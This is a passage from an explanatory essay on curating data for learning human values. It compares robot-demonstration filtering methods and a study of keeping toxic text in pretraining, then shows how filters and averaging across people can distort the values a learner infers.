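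In one test, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and moved it first. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked reliably. A robot trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time. A robot trained on the demonstrations CUPID selected succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. A filter that favoured consistent, predictable movements didn't fix the problem, because it treated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as lower in quality.

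*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of good examples in place of the robot's own attempts. A demonstration scores highly if training on it would make the robot better at reproducing one of these examples. From 100 recordings of a robot grasping a banana, 40 of them failures, the method kept 60. The trained robot succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best alternative selection method. In a simulated task with equal numbers of successes and failures, keeping half of the recordings gave a success rate of 99.2%, compared with 76.0%.

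When the researchers had no good examples for a cabinet-opening task, they used 20 of the robot's own attempts, 15 of which had failed. They lowered the score of any demonstration that resembled the failures. Training on the 100 highest-scoring of the 150 demonstrations then worked better than training on all of them.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *CuraEval*. They compared several selection methods on robomimic's mixed-skill demonstrations, all of which completed the task. The table shows results for the same square nut task with a newer type of policy.

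| Demonstrations kept | Chosen at random | The shortest | Chosen by their version of CUPID | Chosen for diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.8% | 41.7% |
| 150 | 70.7% | 76.5% | 77.2% | 68.5% |
| 225 | 76.3% | 80.4% | 82.0% | 77.0% |
| All 300 | 79.7% | – | – | – |

No selection method did significantly better than using all 300 demonstrations, although modest gains remain possible. Keeping the shortest demonstrations worked about as well as CUPID, which needed roughly 36 hours of processor time to score the demonstrations. Selecting for diversity did worst. When this method kept 75 demonstrations, 51 came from the least skilled operators and only two from the most skilled, presumably because clumsy movements vary more.

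Xu and colleagues also found that one published quality score, based on the frequencies in the robot's movements, almost entirely measured the demonstration's length. Shuffling the positions within a demonstration wouldn't change its score, so the score can't distinguish smooth movements from jerky ones.

The way researchers measure success can make a filter look better than it is. Xu and colleagues first tested each robot repeatedly during training and reported its best result. Keeping only the shortest 225 demonstrations seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested only the finished robots, with more attempts and a different random seed, the same selection scored 79.5%, slightly below the 80.5% for all the data. They made all three changes at once, so it isn't clear which mattered most, but reporting the best of many noisy results favours lucky ones.

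These studies conflict less than they seem to. The largest gains came from datasets with a specific fault, such as failed attempts or a strategy that had stopped working. Gains were much smaller when every demonstration succeeded and the operators differed only in skill. Agia and colleagues themselves found that removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on the square nut task, while about 15% of the data was enough for lifting a cube.

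Faults are much harder to find when the goal is to learn values. A robotics lab can count how often the bin ends up in the right place, but counting how often a machine acted on Ana's values requires asking Ana, or someone who claims to know what they are.

### Reasons to keep bad examples

A dataset that contains only good behaviour may not show what makes it good. If every recorded customer pays for their medicine, a learner can't infer whether paying matters or is just something people do at the till. Adding an example of theft, labelled as bad, lets the learner infer that paying matters.

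Labelling the successful attempts isn't enough, though. Mandlekar and colleagues recorded a successful and a failed attempt from each of 100 starting positions, and used rewards to mark the successes. In every failure, the operator threw a can out of the bin. None of the six algorithms placed the can correctly more than about 75% of the time, and one that the researchers had expected to use the rewards well succeeded only 6% of the time.

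Developers of language models often remove abusive text before *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping some of this text would make a model easier to correct later. They hypothesized that a model trained on little abusive text represents abuse with the same internal signals as unrelated concepts, so suppressing abuse also disrupts those concepts. Training on more examples might give abuse a more distinct representation.

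They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, on cleaned web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its unrestricted discussions. They varied the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% and trained each version twice. They then tried several ways of making the models less abusive, including *steering*, which shifts a model's internal signals away from abuse as it writes. An automatic tool rated the models' output from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text.

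| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model at first but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering barely affected how well it predicted ordinary text, but strong steering harmed its predictions more than the clean model's. The benefit peaked when around 10% of the training data came from 4chan, then shrank.

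This is good evidence that removing bad data can backfire, but only for one small model and one kind of bad data. The researchers kept the amount of clean text constant, so the versions with 4chan posts were also trained on more text. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the toxicity rather than the extra text. Anyone who used the model without the later treatment would also get the more toxic version.

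The experiment also needed labels. The 4chan posts had none during pretraining, but the researchers needed text that people had marked as toxic to find which internal signals represented toxicity. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) had earlier put labels in the training text itself, by attaching a toxicity score or a sentence indicating whether the text was toxic. This cut the probability of toxic output by up to 61% without reducing accuracy on five standard language tasks.

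Both results are about what a model writes. A model that represents abuse clearly is easier to steer away from it, but someone still has to decide which way to steer it.

### What a filter assumes

Filtering out bad behaviour requires a standard of good behaviour, and the person who sets that standard can change the learned values without meaning to. In the driving example, 88% of drivers took the fast road at the first junction and 70% at the second. If a curator regards slow trips as mistakes and removes half of them at both junctions, those shares rise to 94% and 82%. The learned value of a minute then rises from 0.40 to 0.54, and the learned value of the coastal view falls from 2.9 minutes to 2.1.

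The filter has made drivers look more impatient and less fond of the sea view. If the curator removed every slow trip, the data would contain no evidence that anyone liked the view. Google's removal of loops and unusually long trips carries the same risk.

To remove only the mistakes, the curator has to know which drivers took the slow road by accident and which took it for the sea view, but that is what the learner was supposed to find out. Evidence other than the choice itself can partly solve this problem. For example, a driver who turns back after a hundred metres probably made a wrong turn, whether or not they value the view.

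*Data for IRL* requires data to come from many contexts, from many kinds of people and from the present. Filtering can easily violate these requirements.

People apply their values differently in different contexts. Safety means something different in a debate about nuclear disarmament than in one about Covid-19 rules, and personal freedom may be relevant only to the Covid-19 debate. A filter that keeps only calm, well-argued discussions might remove most of that debate and leave the learner with little evidence of how people weigh safety against freedom. A commenter on the post doubted that context was a crucial obstacle and thought that people's poor planning and limited knowledge were much harder problems. That may be right for algorithms that generalise well, but no algorithm can learn about a conflict between two values if the filter has removed every example of it.

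A filter can also reduce the variety of people in a dataset, even if its rule doesn't refer to people. Suppose 80% of trips are urban and 20% are rural, and a rule against long trips keeps 90% of the urban ones and 30% of the rural ones. The rural share falls from 20% to under 8%. Counting each remaining rural trip three times would restore the balance, but it wouldn't bring back the long trips that the rule removed. Selecting for variety in the data wouldn't necessarily help either, since the diversity filter used on the robot data mostly selected clumsy movements.

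The data must be current because values change. *Data for IRL* points out that we would be unhappy with a powerful machine that acted on the values of people in 1522, and that future generations may feel the same about ours. It therefore calls for a continuous supply of new records. But filters also go out of date. In 2019, software that looked for suspicious behaviour might well have flagged a customer who walked into a bank wearing a mask. A curator who kept using it in 2020 would have discarded the records that showed the new norm.

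Checking a sample of the removed records would catch many of these problems, especially if some of the checkers belong to the groups that lose the most records. The checkers would still have to decide which removals were wrong, so checking makes the curator's standard easier to see and challenge but doesn't replace it.

### Whose values does an average represent?

Even a carefully balanced dataset contains people who want different things. A learner that treats them all as a single demonstrator may infer values that none of them hold, just as the learner in the driving example estimated that the view was worth 2.9 minutes, though no driver valued it at that amount.

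*Data for IRL* proposes learning a separate reward function for each person, then choosing actions that take all of them into account. Its examples are a programmer in Silicon Valley and a farmer in India, whose values differ and should both count. It gives a simplified proof that the chosen actions get closer to the best ones for everyone as the number of people in the data grows. But this only works if those people represent everyone else, because adding more programmers would bring the machine's actions closer to what programmers want.

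The proposal also needs a rule for combining reward functions, and behaviour doesn't supply one. Suppose three colleagues have to choose between a park and a swimming pool for an outing. In the past, one has chosen parks over pools 95% of the time, while each of the others has chosen pools 60% of the time. With the noise level fixed at 1, the noisy choice formula gives the park a reward 2.94 higher than the pool's for the first colleague and 0.41 lower for each of the others. On average, the park's reward is 0.71 higher, although two of the three prefer the pool.

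That might be fair if the first colleague cares much more about the outcome. But they may just be more consistent, and choices alone can't show which is true. If we rescaled everyone's rewards so that each person counts equally, the pool would win, but a mild preference for swimming would then count as much as a severe allergy to chlorine. Both rules are defensible, and choosing between them is a judgement about fairness.

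Combining people's rankings can produce something stranger. Suppose three flatmates rank their options for Friday night:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatmate 1 | Cook | Takeaway | Restaurant |
| Flatmate 2 | Takeaway | Restaurant | Cook |
| Flatmate 3 | Restaurant | Cook | Takeaway |

Two of the three flatmates prefer cooking to a takeaway, two prefer a takeaway to a restaurant, and two prefer a restaurant to cooking. No reward function can match all three majorities, because they form a cycle. If T-REX were given these rankings as though they came from one person, its best fit would assign all three options the same reward. That reward function would describe someone with no preference among the options, although every flatmate has one.

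Separate reward functions avoid this for decisions that affect only one person. *Data for IRL* suggests starting each new person's reward function from what the learner has inferred about other people, since people share many values, such as the near-universal belief that it is wrong to hurt others needlessly. The learner then needs only enough of Ana's own behaviour to infer where she differs.

Shared decisions still need a rule that the people affected can accept. The flatmates would probably take turns, which none of their rankings mentions.
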